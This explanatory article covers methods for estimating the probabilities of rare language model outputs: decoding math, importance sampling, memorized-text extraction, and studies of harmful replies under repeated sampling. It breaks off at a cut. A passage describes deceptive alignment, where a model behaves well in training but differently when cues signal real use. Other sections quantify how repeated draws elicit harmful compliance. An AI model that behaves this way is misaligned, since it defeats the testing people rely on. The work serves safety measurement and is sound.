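# Estimating the probabilities of rare language model outputs

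## What is being estimated, and why counting samples is not enough

A large language model writes text by a series of random draws, so the same request can produce different replies. A kind of reply that occurs once in a million replies will almost certainly be missing from a test of a few thousand. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, use the term "low probability estimation" for estimating the probability of such events when random sampling is inadequate. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, approach the same task from physics, where events too rare to simulate directly are an old problem with many established methods.

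The difficulty is that a service handles far more messages than a test does. ChatGPT's users sent more than 3 billion messages a day in August 2025, according to Reporter.gr's *OpenAI*, which relays CNBC. The service then had about 700 million weekly users. It had more than 1.2 billion by December 2026, according to Sostav's *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн* (2026), which relays Bloomberg, so the daily message count has probably grown too. Even at the older volume, a reply with a probability of one in a million would occur about 3,000 times a day.

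### From text to probabilities

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The small models in Wu and Hilton's experiments have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. For any stretch of text, the model computes one number for every token in the vocabulary, the logit, and a higher logit means that the token is a likelier continuation. A function named softmax turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

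$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature, for now equal to 1. Take a vocabulary of four tokens with logits 2, 1, 0 and −3. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 0.05, which add up to 11.16, and dividing each by that total gives probabilities of 66%, 24%, 9% and 0.4%. The exponential of a finite number is never zero, so every token keeps some probability, however absurd it would be as a continuation.

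The program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It stops when the draw is a special end-of-output token or when the text reaches a length limit. Each draw depends on everything before it, so the probability of a whole output $y$ for a prompt $x$ is the product of its tokens' probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

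Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.01 make an output with probability 0.001, the product of the three. This product shrinks quickly as outputs get longer. An output of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a probability of about $8 \times 10^{-31}$. Any particular long text is therefore very improbable, even an ordinary one.

For this reason, the quantity of interest is almost always the probability of a target behavior, a yes-or-no property that many outputs share, rather than the probability of one exact text. It equals the sum of the probabilities of all the outputs that have the property. A judge, which may be a short program or another language model, decides whether a given output has it. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a companion post to Wu and Hilton's paper, gives the example of buggy code, where an output has the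 property if GPT-4, asked whether the code contains bugs, ends its response with yes. Nobody can compute the sum directly, because Wu and Hilton's vocabulary allows about $10^{468}$ possible outputs of 100 tokens. Estimating it requires sampling or finding some way to reason about the model's internals.

### Decoding settings

The decoding setting is the set of changes an operator makes to the next-token probabilities before each draw. One of these is temperature, the divisor $T$ in the formula above. A value below 1 shifts probability toward the likely tokens, and a value above 1 flattens the distribution. As $T$ falls to 0, the probability of the top token rises to 1. In this limit, called greedy decoding, the program always picks the token with the highest logit, so the same prompt always yields the same output.

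Truncation sets the probability of unlikely tokens to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. Top-k keeps the $k$ most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the top token's. In the four-token example, top-k with $k = 2$ keeps two tokens. Top-p at 0.95 keeps three, because the first two add up to only 91%. Min-p at 0.1 sets the threshold at 6.6% and also keeps three. All three rules give zero probability to the fourth token, and so to every output that has it at that position.

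The probability of a behavior therefore has a definite value only for a fixed decoding setting, and it can change considerably between settings. Wu and Hilton use temperature 0, while Dorman and colleagues sample at temperature 1 with no truncation.

### Rare prompts and rare draws

Under greedy decoding, the prompt determines whether the behavior occurs, so the only randomness is in which prompt arrives. Wu and Hilton study this case. They build prompts from tokens drawn independently at random, such as strings of hexadecimal characters, or the words "He screamed:" followed by random fragments in capitals, and ask how often a chosen target token is the model's most likely next token. Their targets have probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. The setting is artificial in two ways. Wu and Hilton know their prompt distribution exactly, which no operator of a public service does, and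 a simple filter could catch a single forbidden token. ARC concedes the second point, and expects the behaviors that worry people to involve long outputs or actions in the outside world.

A behavior can also be rare among the replies to a single prompt. An ordinary prompt, which a tester may well have tried, can produce it in one of ten thousand sampled replies. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five openly available, safety-trained models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. The requests were plainly worded, with no jailbreak (a phrasing designed to get around a model's safety training). For each request, they took one greedy reply and 10,000 replies at temperature 1 from each model. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful greedy reply to 1.6% of the requests, but at least one harmful sampled reply to 74.0%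 of them. The share of requests that drew a harmful reply rose from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4 and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B. Qwen2.5-7B tied with Llama-3.1-8B on greedy replies but was ten points lower on sampled replies, at 63.9%, so one reply per request does not reliably rank the models.

Some of those hits could be the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, then over 10,000 replies it would flag at least one for 63% of requests, even if the model never misbehaved. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B limits how much this can explain. Even if all of its hits were false alarms, spread evenly across requests, the false alarm rate would be only about 2 in 100,000. But the judge's error rate may vary with a model's style of reply, and the measure is very sensitive to such errors because one false alarm in 10,000 replies is enough to count a request as a hit.

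### Three probabilities

Write $C(y) = 1$ when an output shows the behavior and $C(y) = 0$ when it does not. Wu and Hilton's quantity is a probability over prompts. With prompts drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and a deterministic model $M$ it is

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}[\,C(M(x)) = 1\,]$$

Angell and colleagues hold the prompt fixed and ask about the draw. Their "query-risk" is the elicitation probability of one prompt:

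$$r(x) = \Pr_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}[\,C(y) = 1\,]$$

An operator usually wants to know the risk over a whole deployment, which is the chance that the behavior occurs at least once in all the requests the service will answer.

A simple relation ties these together. Averaging $r(x)$ over the prompts that users send gives the probability $\bar r$ that a random request produces the behavior. Under greedy decoding $r(x)$ is always 0 or 1, and the average reduces to Wu and Hilton's quantity. If $n$ requests arrive independently, the chance of at least one occurrence is

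$$1 - (1 - \bar r)^n$$

For a million requests and $\bar r = 10^{-6}$, this is 63%. The expected number of occurrences is one, but some batches of a million contain two or three and 37% contain none. In a footnote with these same numbers, Angell and colleagues treat the expected count as the probability. The two are nearly equal when the expected count is far below 1 but diverge as it approaches 1. Over 3 billion requests, even a behavior with a probability of one in a billion has a 95% chance of occurring at least once.

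The average doesn't show how the risk is spread across prompts. A value of $10^{-6}$ could mean that every prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behavior, or that one prompt in a million produces it every time. The deployment risk is the same in both cases as long as the mix of prompts stays the same. But in the second case, someone who finds the trigger can produce the behavior at will, whereas in the first, sending the same prompt 10,000 times gives only about a 1% chance of producing it at least once.

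### What the numbers are for

ARC describes several situations in which such an estimate would be useful. The clearest is when a single occurrence would be unacceptable and the model will meet far more inputs in use than it met in training. Good behavior throughout training is then weak evidence that the output will never occur in use. Dorman and colleagues generated on the order of a billion tokens to chart how two properties of the output vary in one small model that writes children's stories. By May 2026, Google's systems were processing more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, according to Pichai (2026) in *I/O 2026*, which is more than a billion tokens a second.

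The mix of prompts also changes over time. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, examined OpenAI's monthly classifications of a million consumer requests. Between July 2024 and September 2026, writing tasks fell from 34.1% to 21.4% of the total, while requests for images and other media rose from 2.0% to 8.8%. The sample leaves out business accounts and users who opted out of training, so the true mix differs somewhat. If a behavior occurred only in response to media requests, at a constant rate, its frequency across all requests would have risen 4.4-fold in those 26 months with no change to the model. An attacker can shift the mix much faster by choosing which prompts to send.

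ARC is also particularly concerned with deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well in training but differently once rare cues in its input indicate real use. Testers cannot test for a cue they cannot guess. ARC suggests defining a prompt distribution wide enough to give some probability, perhaps a minute one, to any input that could occur in deployment, and then estimating the probability of catastrophic behavior under that distribution. Because the distribution is so wide, this probability could be extremely small even for a dangerous model, so the estimation method must be able to distinguish between tiny probabilities.

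### What counting can establish

Naive sampling means drawing $N$ outputs from the model as deployed and reporting the share that shows the behavior. This estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the test approaches the true probability. But if the true probability is $10^{-6}$ and a single test draws 10,000 outputs, its estimate must be either zero or at least a hundred times too high. About 99 tests in 100 find no cases and give an estimate of zero. Nearly all the others find one case and give an estimate of $10^{-4}$.

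Finding nothing does carry some information. If the true probability is $p$, the chance of $N$ clean draws in a row is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives an upper bound, at 95% confidence, of

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

10,000 clean draws rule out probabilities above about 3 in 10,000, but for a service with 3 billion requests a day, a probability below that bound could still mean up to about 900,000 occurrences daily. Lowering the bound to one expected occurrence a day would take 9 billion clean draws, equal to three days of the service's traffic, and the tester would have to draw the prompts from the same mix that users send. Wu and Hilton also point out that when the probability is well below $1/N$, the count is almost always zero, so it cannot distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$.

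When the behavior does turn up, the precision of the estimate depends on the number of hits. The standard error of the observed share is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. Divided by $p$, for small $p$, this is

$$\text{relative error} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}}$$

and $Np$ is simply the expected number of hits. An error of 10% takes 100 hits, and at a probability of $10^{-6}$ it takes $10^8$ draws to collect them. That 10% is one standard error. A 95% interval of plus or minus 10% would need nearly four times as many.

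| True probability | Chance that 10,000 draws show nothing | Draws needed for 10% error | Expected occurrences in 3 billion requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | practically 0 | 10 thousand | 30 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 1 million | 300,000 |
| 1 in a million | 99% | 100 million | 3,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 99.999% | 100 billion | 3 |

Wu and Hilton scored their methods against reference values, the ground truth, which they estimated by running each model on $2^{32}$ random prompts (about 4.3 billion) from each prompt distribution. This was feasible because their models have at most four layers. If a target token has a probability of $10^{-5}$, that many prompts produce about 43,000 hits, and the reference value has an error of about half a percent. At $10^{-9}$ they produce only about four hits, and the error is near 50%.

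### Drawing from a different distribution

Importance sampling gets around the shortage of hits by drawing from a substitute distribution in which the behavior is common, and then correcting for the substitution. Let $p(y)$ be the probability of an output under the original model and $q(y)$ its probability under the substitute, the proposal distribution. The wanted probability $P$ is a sum over outputs, and each term can be multiplied and divided by $q(y)$:

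$$P = \sum_y p(y)\,C(y) = \sum_y q(y)\,\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,C(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,C(y)\right]$$

The last expression is an average over draws from $q$. The ratio $w(y) = p(y)/q(y)$ is the importance weight. A tester draws $N$ outputs from the proposal $q$, adds up the weights of those that show the behavior, and divides by $N$. An output that is a thousand times more likely under $q$ than under $p$ counts as a thousandth of a hit. Both probabilities are products over tokens, so the tester runs the same text through both models, sums the log probabilities of the tokens under each, and takes the exponential of the difference. This requires access to the token probabilities, which a chat interface alone does not provide. The identity also holds for prompts, with the prompt distribution as $p$. Wu and Hilton use it this way, while Angell and colleagues and Dorman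 and colleagues apply it to outputs.

Suppose, as an ideal case, that the behavior has probability $10^{-6}$ under the model and 0.1 under the proposal, and that every output showing it has the same weight, which must then be $10^{-5}$. A thousand draws from the proposal produce about 100 hits. Exactly 100 hits would give an estimate of $100 \times 10^{-5} / 1000 = 10^{-6}$, and 90 would give $0.9 \times 10^{-6}$. The relative standard error is 9.5%, about the same as naive sampling achieves with 100 million draws.

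Real weights vary, and the variation has a price. If the proposal shows the behavior with probability $Q$, and the weights among the hits have a standard deviation of $v$ times their mean, then

$$\text{relative error} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{1+v^2}{Q} - 1\right)}$$

With $v = 0$ and $Q = 0.1$ this reproduces the 9.5%. With $v = 3$ the error from the same thousand draws is 31%. The proposal therefore has to make the behavior common and also produce its various forms in roughly the same proportions as the original model. A perfect proposal would be the original distribution restricted to the outputs that show the behavior. Every draw would then be a hit and every weight would equal $P$, so a single draw would give $P$ exactly. But constructing this proposal would require already knowing $P$, and Angell and colleagues note that sampling from it is generally intractable.

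Dividing by $q(y)$ requires that the proposal give a nonzero probability to every output with the target behavior that the original model can produce. Angell and colleagues state a stricter condition, that the proposal's support (the set of outputs it can produce) must include every output the original model can produce. The stricter condition is safer because nobody has a list in advance of the outputs that show the behavior. Sampling the proposal with top-k or top-p can easily violate it, because truncation gives some outputs zero probability.

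Suppose half of the behavior's probability of $10^{-6}$ lies in outputs that the proposal cannot produce. With more draws, the estimate converges to $5 \times 10^{-7}$, and the error bars computed from the sample are small even though the estimate is half the true value. Almost the same thing happens when the support condition holds but the proposal produces outputs from the missing half only once in a million draws. A sample of 1,000 will contain none of those outputs 99.9% of the time, and the estimate will be about half the true value. In the rare sample that does contain one, its weight of 0.5 raises the estimate to about 500 times the true value. Mixing a small share of the original model into the proposal at every token guarantees the support condition, but a sample of practical size may still not include the outputs that the proposal would otherwise have missed.

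## How temperature and truncation change a rare output's probability

Lowering a model's temperature from 1 to 0.7, or turning on top-p, changes the probability of nearly every output the model can produce. A rare output's probability can change by several orders of magnitude or drop to exactly zero. The size of the change depends largely on whether the output contains one very unlikely token or many slightly unlikely ones.

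### The effect on a single token

The softmax formula takes logits, but the effect of temperature is easier to see from the probabilities at temperature 1. Call these $p_i$, and let $Z$ be the sum of the exponentials $e^{z_j}$. Then $e^{z_i} = Z p_i$, and the formula at temperature $T$ becomes

$$p_i(T) = \frac{(Z p_i)^{1/T}}{\sum_j (Z p_j)^{1/T}} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

because $Z^{1/T}$ cancels. A token's probability at temperature $T$ is therefore proportional to its probability at temperature 1 raised to the power $1/T$. At a temperature of 0.5 this means squaring every probability and rescaling the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 2 it means taking square roots.

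Suppose that three tokens have probabilities 0.90, 0.0999 and 0.0001 at temperature 1. Their squares are 0.81, 0.00998 and $10^{-8}$, which add up to 0.82, so at temperature 0.5 the rare token has a probability of $1.2 \times 10^{-8}$. The same calculation at other temperatures gives:

| Decoding setting | Top token | Middle token | Rare token |
|---|---|---|---|
| $T = 0.5$ | 98.8% | 1.2% | $1.2 \times 10^{-8}$ |
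| $T = 0.7$ | 95.9% | 4.1% | $2.2 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| $T = 1$ | 90.0% | 10.0% | $1.0 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| $T = 1.5$ | 81.1% | 18.7% | $1.9 \times 10^{-3}$ |
| $T = 1$, top-p 0.95 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0 |

Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.5 lowers the top token's probability by less than a fifth but raises the rare token's about 150,000-fold. When one token dominates, the sum in the denominator stays close to 1, so the rare token's probability is roughly $p^{1/T}$, where $p$ is its probability at temperature 1. For example, a token with a probability of $10^{-4}$ at temperature 1 has a probability of about $10^{-4/T}$ at temperature $T$, which is $10^{-5.7}$ at a temperature of 0.7.

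Tokens between the top and the bottom don't always move in one direction. Differentiating the logarithm of $p_i(T)$ with respect to $1/T$ gives

$$\ln p_i - \sum_j p_j(T) \ln p_j$$

so a small cut in temperature raises a token's probability exactly when its log probability is above the average at the current temperature. The top token always gains from cooling and the rarest always loses. The middle token in the example has a probability near 33% at extremely high temperatures, 36% at $T = 5$, 25% at $T = 2$ and 10% at $T = 1$.

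Top-p at 0.95 keeps the first two tokens and removes the rare one, so it can never be sampled. If the program applies both temperature and top-p, their order matters. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 first raises the top token's probability to 98.8%, so top-p at 0.95 then removes the middle token too. If the program truncates first, the middle token stays and ends up with a probability of 1.2%. With top-k the order makes no difference, because temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens.

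### Two behaviors with the same probability

Although a single token's probability follows a simple rule, no general conversion factor turns a behavior's probability at one temperature into its probability at another. Two behaviors can have almost the same probability at temperature 1 but different probabilities at another temperature.

Behavior A depends on a single token with a probability of $10^{-4}$, where the only alternative token has a probability of 0.9999. A model that almost always begins its reply by refusing, but very occasionally agrees and then complies, would be close to this case. Behavior B requires ten tokens in a row, each with a probability of 0.4, where the alternative at every step has a probability of 0.6. Its probability is $0.4^{10}$, or about $1.05 \times 10^{-4}$.

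| Decoding setting | Behavior A | Behavior B |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0 | 0 |
| $T = 0.5$ | $1.0 \times 10^{-8}$ | $7.6 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| $T = 0.7$ | $1.9 \times 10^{-6}$ | $3.6 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| $T = 1$ | $1.0 \times 10^{-4}$ | $1.05 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| $T = 1.5$ | $2.2 \times 10^{-3}$ | $2.3 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| $T = 1$, top-p 0.9 | 0 | $1.05 \times 10^{-4}$ |

Halving the temperature from 1 divides the probability of A by 10,000 and that of B by about 14. Raising it to 1.5 makes A about nine times as likely as B. Top-p at 0.9 makes A impossible because the alternative token alone has more than 90% of the probability. It does not affect B, since both tokens are needed to reach 90%. A tester who draws 10,000 outputs at temperature 1 would expect to see A and B about once each, and could not tell from those counts how differently the two respond to a new setting.

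The difference comes from the rescaling. For a whole output $y$, the formula at temperature $T$ is

$$p_T(y \mid x) = \prod_t \frac{p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^{1/T}}{S_t(T)}, \qquad S_t(T) = \sum_v p(v \mid x, y_{<t})^{1/T}$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the output before position $t$ and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. At $T = 0.5$, the product of the numerators is about $10^{-8}$ for both behaviors. The denominator is 0.9998 for A. For B it is $0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52$ at each of the ten steps, and $0.52^{10}$ is about 0.0014, so dividing by it makes B some 700 times likelier than the numerators alone would suggest. Where the model is nearly certain of the next token, $S_t$ is close to 1. Where several tokens are plausible, it is much smaller at temperatures below 1, and every token gains from the rescaling.

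A behavior usually covers many outputs, each with its own product of denominators, so changing the temperature also changes which forms of the behavior are most common. Suppose A and B are two routes to the same harmful reply and contribute equally to its probability at temperature 1. At 0.5, B would account for 99.9% of it. A tester can sometimes reweight samples from one setting to represent another, but this requires the probabilities of the individual tokens.

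Truncation can also make a rare behavior more likely. After removing the unlikely tokens, the program divides the remaining probabilities by their total, $m_t$, so an output that survives at every step has probability

$$p_{\text{trunc}}(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{\prod_t m_t}$$

Under top-p at 0.95, each $m_t$ is at least 0.95, so truncation can make a 100-token output up to $0.95^{-100}$, or about 169, times as likely. Operators use top-p to suppress strange text, but it could also raise the probability of an unwanted combination of ordinary words.

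### Tempering each token or the whole output

The temperature setting of a language model acts on one token at a time. A different operation with a similar name raises the probability of each complete output to the power $1/T$ and rescales over all possible outputs:

$$q_T(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)^{1/T}}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)^{1/T}}$$

The numerator is the same as before. The denominator here is a single constant for all outputs, whereas the product of the $S_t(T)$ depends on the text the model has written so far. This can change the result a lot.

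In a toy example with two-token outputs, the first token is *a* with probability 0.6 or *b* with probability 0.4. Ten equally likely tokens can follow *a*, so each of those outputs has probability 0.06. Only one token can follow *b*, so that output has probability 0.4. Per-token tempering at $T = 0.5$ gives *b*, and therefore the output that starts with it, probability $0.16/0.52$, or 31%. Whole-output tempering at the same temperature squares the probabilities of the complete outputs, giving 0.16 for the one that starts with *b* and 0.0036 for each of the ten others. After normalization, the output that starts with *b* has probability $0.16/0.196$, or 82%.

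Per-token tempering makes *b* less likely because it compares only the first tokens, while whole-output tempering accounts for *a* leading to many outputs that are individually unlikely. As $T$ approaches 0, per-token tempering becomes greedy decoding and starts with *a*, while whole-output tempering converges on the most probable complete output, which starts with *b*. The two methods agree when the denominators do not depend on the earlier tokens, as in behavior B if every step offers the same choice between probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

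Whole-output tempering appears, without that name, in the work of Dorman and colleagues. Their method multiplies an output's probability by $e^{-\lambda \phi(y)}$, where $\phi$ is some measured property of the text and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the bias. One of the two properties they study is the log probability of the output itself. With $\phi(y) = \ln p(y \mid x)$ the product becomes

$$e^{-\lambda \ln p(y \mid x)}\, p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)^{1-\lambda}$$

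which is whole-output tempering with $1/T = 1 - \lambda$. Setting $\lambda = -1$ corresponds to $T = 0.5$. The rescaling constant is a sum over all possible completions, and Dorman and colleagues treat it as an unknown that they have to estimate. Per-token tempering needs only a sum over the vocabulary at each step, which the program can compute exactly, and that makes it practical for a running service. But results from one method cannot stand in for the other, even at the same nominal temperature.

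### Why operators truncate

The usual reason for truncation is that a model's low-ranked tokens, though each is unlikely, have enough total probability that one will often appear in a long output. Suppose that the implausible tokens together have a probability of 2% at each step. Over 100 tokens, the chance of drawing at least one of them is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or 87%. Once such a token is in the text, the model has to continue from it, and the rest of the output may go wrong.

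This would matter less if the model's small probabilities were accurate, since human writing also contains many surprising words. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell tested their accuracy in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022). Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so they made an artificial language in which they could compute it. They trained a version of GPT-2 on 1.5 million sentences of web text and treated the sentences it generated as the language. They then trained other models on a million of these sentences and compared the probabilities those models gave to 500,000 new ones with the true values.

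The models underestimated the probabilities of the new sentences, especially the rarer ones. To find out where the missing probability had gone, LeBrun and colleagues altered sentences to make them ill-formed, and found that the models tended to overestimate the probabilities of rare ill-formed sequences. Training on 30 million sentences reduced the underestimation but did not remove it. Even when a model had learned the probabilities of its training sentences almost perfectly, it still underestimated those of new sentences.

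These results support truncation. If the low-probability region contains too much garbled text, cutting it off should improve the average output. But truncation also removes well-formed rare sentences, to which the models already give too little probability. The experiments used small, older models, and the distortion may be much larger or smaller in current ones.

The error that LeBrun and colleagues measured is not itself a problem for risk estimation, because an operator wants to know how often the deployed model will produce the behavior, whether or not a person would have written the same thing. But the estimate needs to use the same truncation rule as the service. If the service truncates and the tester does not, the tester may spend most of the effort on outputs that users can never receive. If only the tester truncates, the tester will assign a probability of zero to behaviors that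 do occur.

### Exact probabilities for memorized text

A tester can compute the probability of one particular text under any decoding setting without drawing samples. Research on memorization does this to measure how readily a model reproduces passages from its training data. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, split a passage into a 50-token prompt and the 50 tokens that follow. They run the complete passage through the model and record the next-token probabilities at every position. They then apply top-k with $k = 40$ at each position in the continuation and look up the probability of the token that comes next in the passage. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole continuation. If any token in the continuation falls outside the top 40, the continuation has a probability of zero.

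In a check that generated 1,000 continuations for each of 250 passages, the observed frequencies matched the computed values. The calculation takes the same amount of compute for a probability of $10^{-20}$ as for one of 10%. Repeating it for other settings also takes little compute, because the temperature and the truncation rule act only on the logits, which the tester already has.

One example shows how much greedy decoding can miss. Pythia 12B, the larger model in the example, ranks the correct token first at 49 of a passage's 50 positions and second at the other. Greedy decoding follows the passage for 36 tokens, takes the wrong token at the 37th, and never returns to the original text. With top-k sampling at temperature 1, the model reproduces the passage with a probability of 16.2%, so a user would need about six attempts on average. The passage as a whole is more probable than the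 text greedy decoding produces.

A simplified version of this case shows that lowering the temperature can raise the passage's probability before reducing it. Suppose 49 tokens each have a probability of 0.98, and one more has a probability of 0.4 against a single alternative at 0.6. The passage then has a probability of 14.9% at temperature 1. At 0.5 the probability rises to 30.1%, because the gain on the 49 likely tokens outweighs the loss on the second-ranked one. It falls to 1.7% at 0.1 and to zero under greedy decoding. Trials at only temperatures 1 and 0 would miss the peak between them.

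In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues applied the calculation to 200 books and 14 models, with $k = 40$ and temperature 1. They count a 50-token continuation as extracted if its probability is at least 0.1%, which requires the tokens to have a geometric mean probability of about 87%. A continuation with 90% at every token would have a probability of only 0.5%. A quotation from *The Great Gatsby* had a probability of 35.2% in the 30-billion-parameter version of Llama 1, so generating it would take fewer than three attempts on average. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), a passage from the same novel has a probability of 14.3% in the 13-billion-parameter version, although greedy decoding fails to reproduce it.

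Hayes and colleagues also varied $k$, the top-p threshold and the temperature one at a time, using 10,000 passages from a collection of Enron emails and a smaller model, Pythia 2.8B. Greedy decoding reproduced 1.3% of the passages. Under top-k with $k = 40$, users with unlimited attempts could extract 9.04%. The other roughly 9,000 passages each contain at least one token outside the top 40, so their probability is exactly zero. Without truncation, at temperature 1, all 10,000 have a probability above zero, although many of these probabilities are minute.

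In their results, the riskiest setting depended on the number of attempts. With one attempt, about 1.5% of the passages had at least a 10% chance of appearing at $k = 2$, compared with fewer than 1.3% at $k = 40$ and $k = 80$. With many attempts, the share was higher at the larger values of $k$. The rescaling formula explains this pattern. A passage has zero probability until $k$ is large enough to include its lowest-ranked token. Further increases in $k$ lower its probability, because the probability at each step is divided among more tokens. Small values of $k$ therefore allow fewer passages but produce those more reliably. The trends for top-p and temperature were similar, and lower values generally led to less extraction over many attempts.

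The decoding setting can also reverse a comparison between models. Under greedy decoding, Pythia 1B reproduced more of the emails than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size trained on the same data. Under top-k with $k = 40$, GPT-Neo 1.3B had the higher extraction rate at every number of attempts that Hayes and colleagues tried, so extra attempts cannot explain the reversal.

The calculation does not extend easily from a single text to a behavior. Hayes and colleagues consider counting a continuation as a match even if one of its 50 tokens is different. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, about 1.6 million texts would then match, and allowing two different tokens raises the number to more than a trillion. Harmful replies to a request can take far more forms than this and have no reference text, so measuring their probability requires sampling.

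### Measured effects on harmful replies

Angell and colleagues compared five models' greedy and sampled replies to 313 harmful requests. They counted a reply as harmful if the benchmark's judge model scored it 0.75 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Harmful greedy reply | At least one harmful reply in 10,000 draws at $T = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
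| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The greedy percentages of the last four models correspond to five, five, three and one of the 313 requests, so one or two replies could change their order. The sampled figures separate the models much more clearly. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tie under greedy decoding. With sampling, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B up to about 1,000 draws per request, and to more requests beyond that. All draws were at temperature 1, so the reversal comes from the number of draws alone. It would occur if Qwen2.5-7B had more requests with a fairly high elicitation probability and Llama-3.1-8B had more with a very low one.

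The two columns of the table differ in both the decoding setting and the number of draws, so the increase from 1.6% to 74.0% does not measure the effect of temperature alone. The table lacks the share of harmful replies in a single draw per request at temperature 1, which could be higher or lower than the greedy share. Suppose that 74% of the requests had an elicitation probability of one in a thousand and the rest had zero. Nearly all of those 74% would produce a harmful reply within 10,000 draws, but one draw per request would produce harmful replies to only 0.07% of all requests, far below the greedy 1.6%. If the probability were one half, a single draw per request would produce harmful replies to 37%.

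The comparison is more direct for someone who can send the same request 10,000 times, because 10,000 greedy attempts are in principle no more likely to succeed than one. The table then shows what that person gains from a service that samples at temperature 1, but not whether an ordinary user, who asks once, is safer at temperature 0.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, varied only temperature, with top-k and top-p switched off. Four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 harmful requests five times at each of four temperatures. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labeled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table gives the share of requests whose five labels were not all the same.

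| Temperature | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 4.9% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 9.9% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 11.3% |
| 1 | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 12.6% |

On average, the share rises from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1. It more than quadruples for Llama-3.1-8B but increases by a factor of about 1.5 for Qwen3-8B, where it barely changes above a temperature of 0.3. Some of the variation in labels is between refusal and partial compliance. With all four temperatures pooled, 24.9% of requests drew more than one label. That fell to 17.8% when Larsen merged partial compliance with full compliance, and to 11.4% when he merged it with refusal.

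The share of fully compliant replies was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, even though labels varied more at that temperature. Larsen suggests that these replies may be less coherent and so fail to answer the request. The low share could also follow from the temperature formula, because raising the temperature makes compliance more likely where the model would usually refuse and less likely where it would usually comply. If compliance falls more on the second group of requests than it rises on the first, average compliance falls even though more requests can produce a harmful reply.

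Five draws per setting reveal only fairly common behavior. If a request has a 10% chance of drawing a label other than the usual one, five replies will include such a label 41% of the time. If the chance is one in 10,000, they will include one 0.05% of the time. The same limit affects Larsen's estimate of how many attempts an attacker would need. The median was two attempts among the 454 request-model pairings that produced at least one fully compliant reply in 20 draws. But a pairing with an elicitation probability of one in a thousand had only a 2% chance of being included, so we can learn little about rare compliance from the median.

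Greedy decoding is also not fully deterministic in practice. At temperature 0, Llama-3.1-8B gave five identical replies to 73.4% of the requests, and Qwen2.5-7B to only 17.6%. Larsen attributes this mainly to rounding in the graphics processors, which can vary with how the software batches requests. When two tokens have almost equal logits, a small rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the replies then diverge. Some of the disagreement also comes from the judge, which gave differing labels to identical replies for nine of the 154 requests that Qwen2.5-7B answered the same way all five times. An elicitation probability at temperature 0 may therefore lie between 0 and 1, and a single greedy reply does not always show whether the model will refuse a request.

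## Importance sampling over prompts

Under greedy decoding, a behavior's probability is the total probability of the prompts that trigger it. Importance sampling lets a tester search for those prompts and still estimate the behavior's original probability. Wu and Hilton designed two importance sampling methods and tested them on models small enough to find the correct probabilities by brute force.

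### The test bed

The three models are transformers with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and Python code. For each model, Wu and Hilton asked how often a chosen target token has the highest logit after a random prompt.

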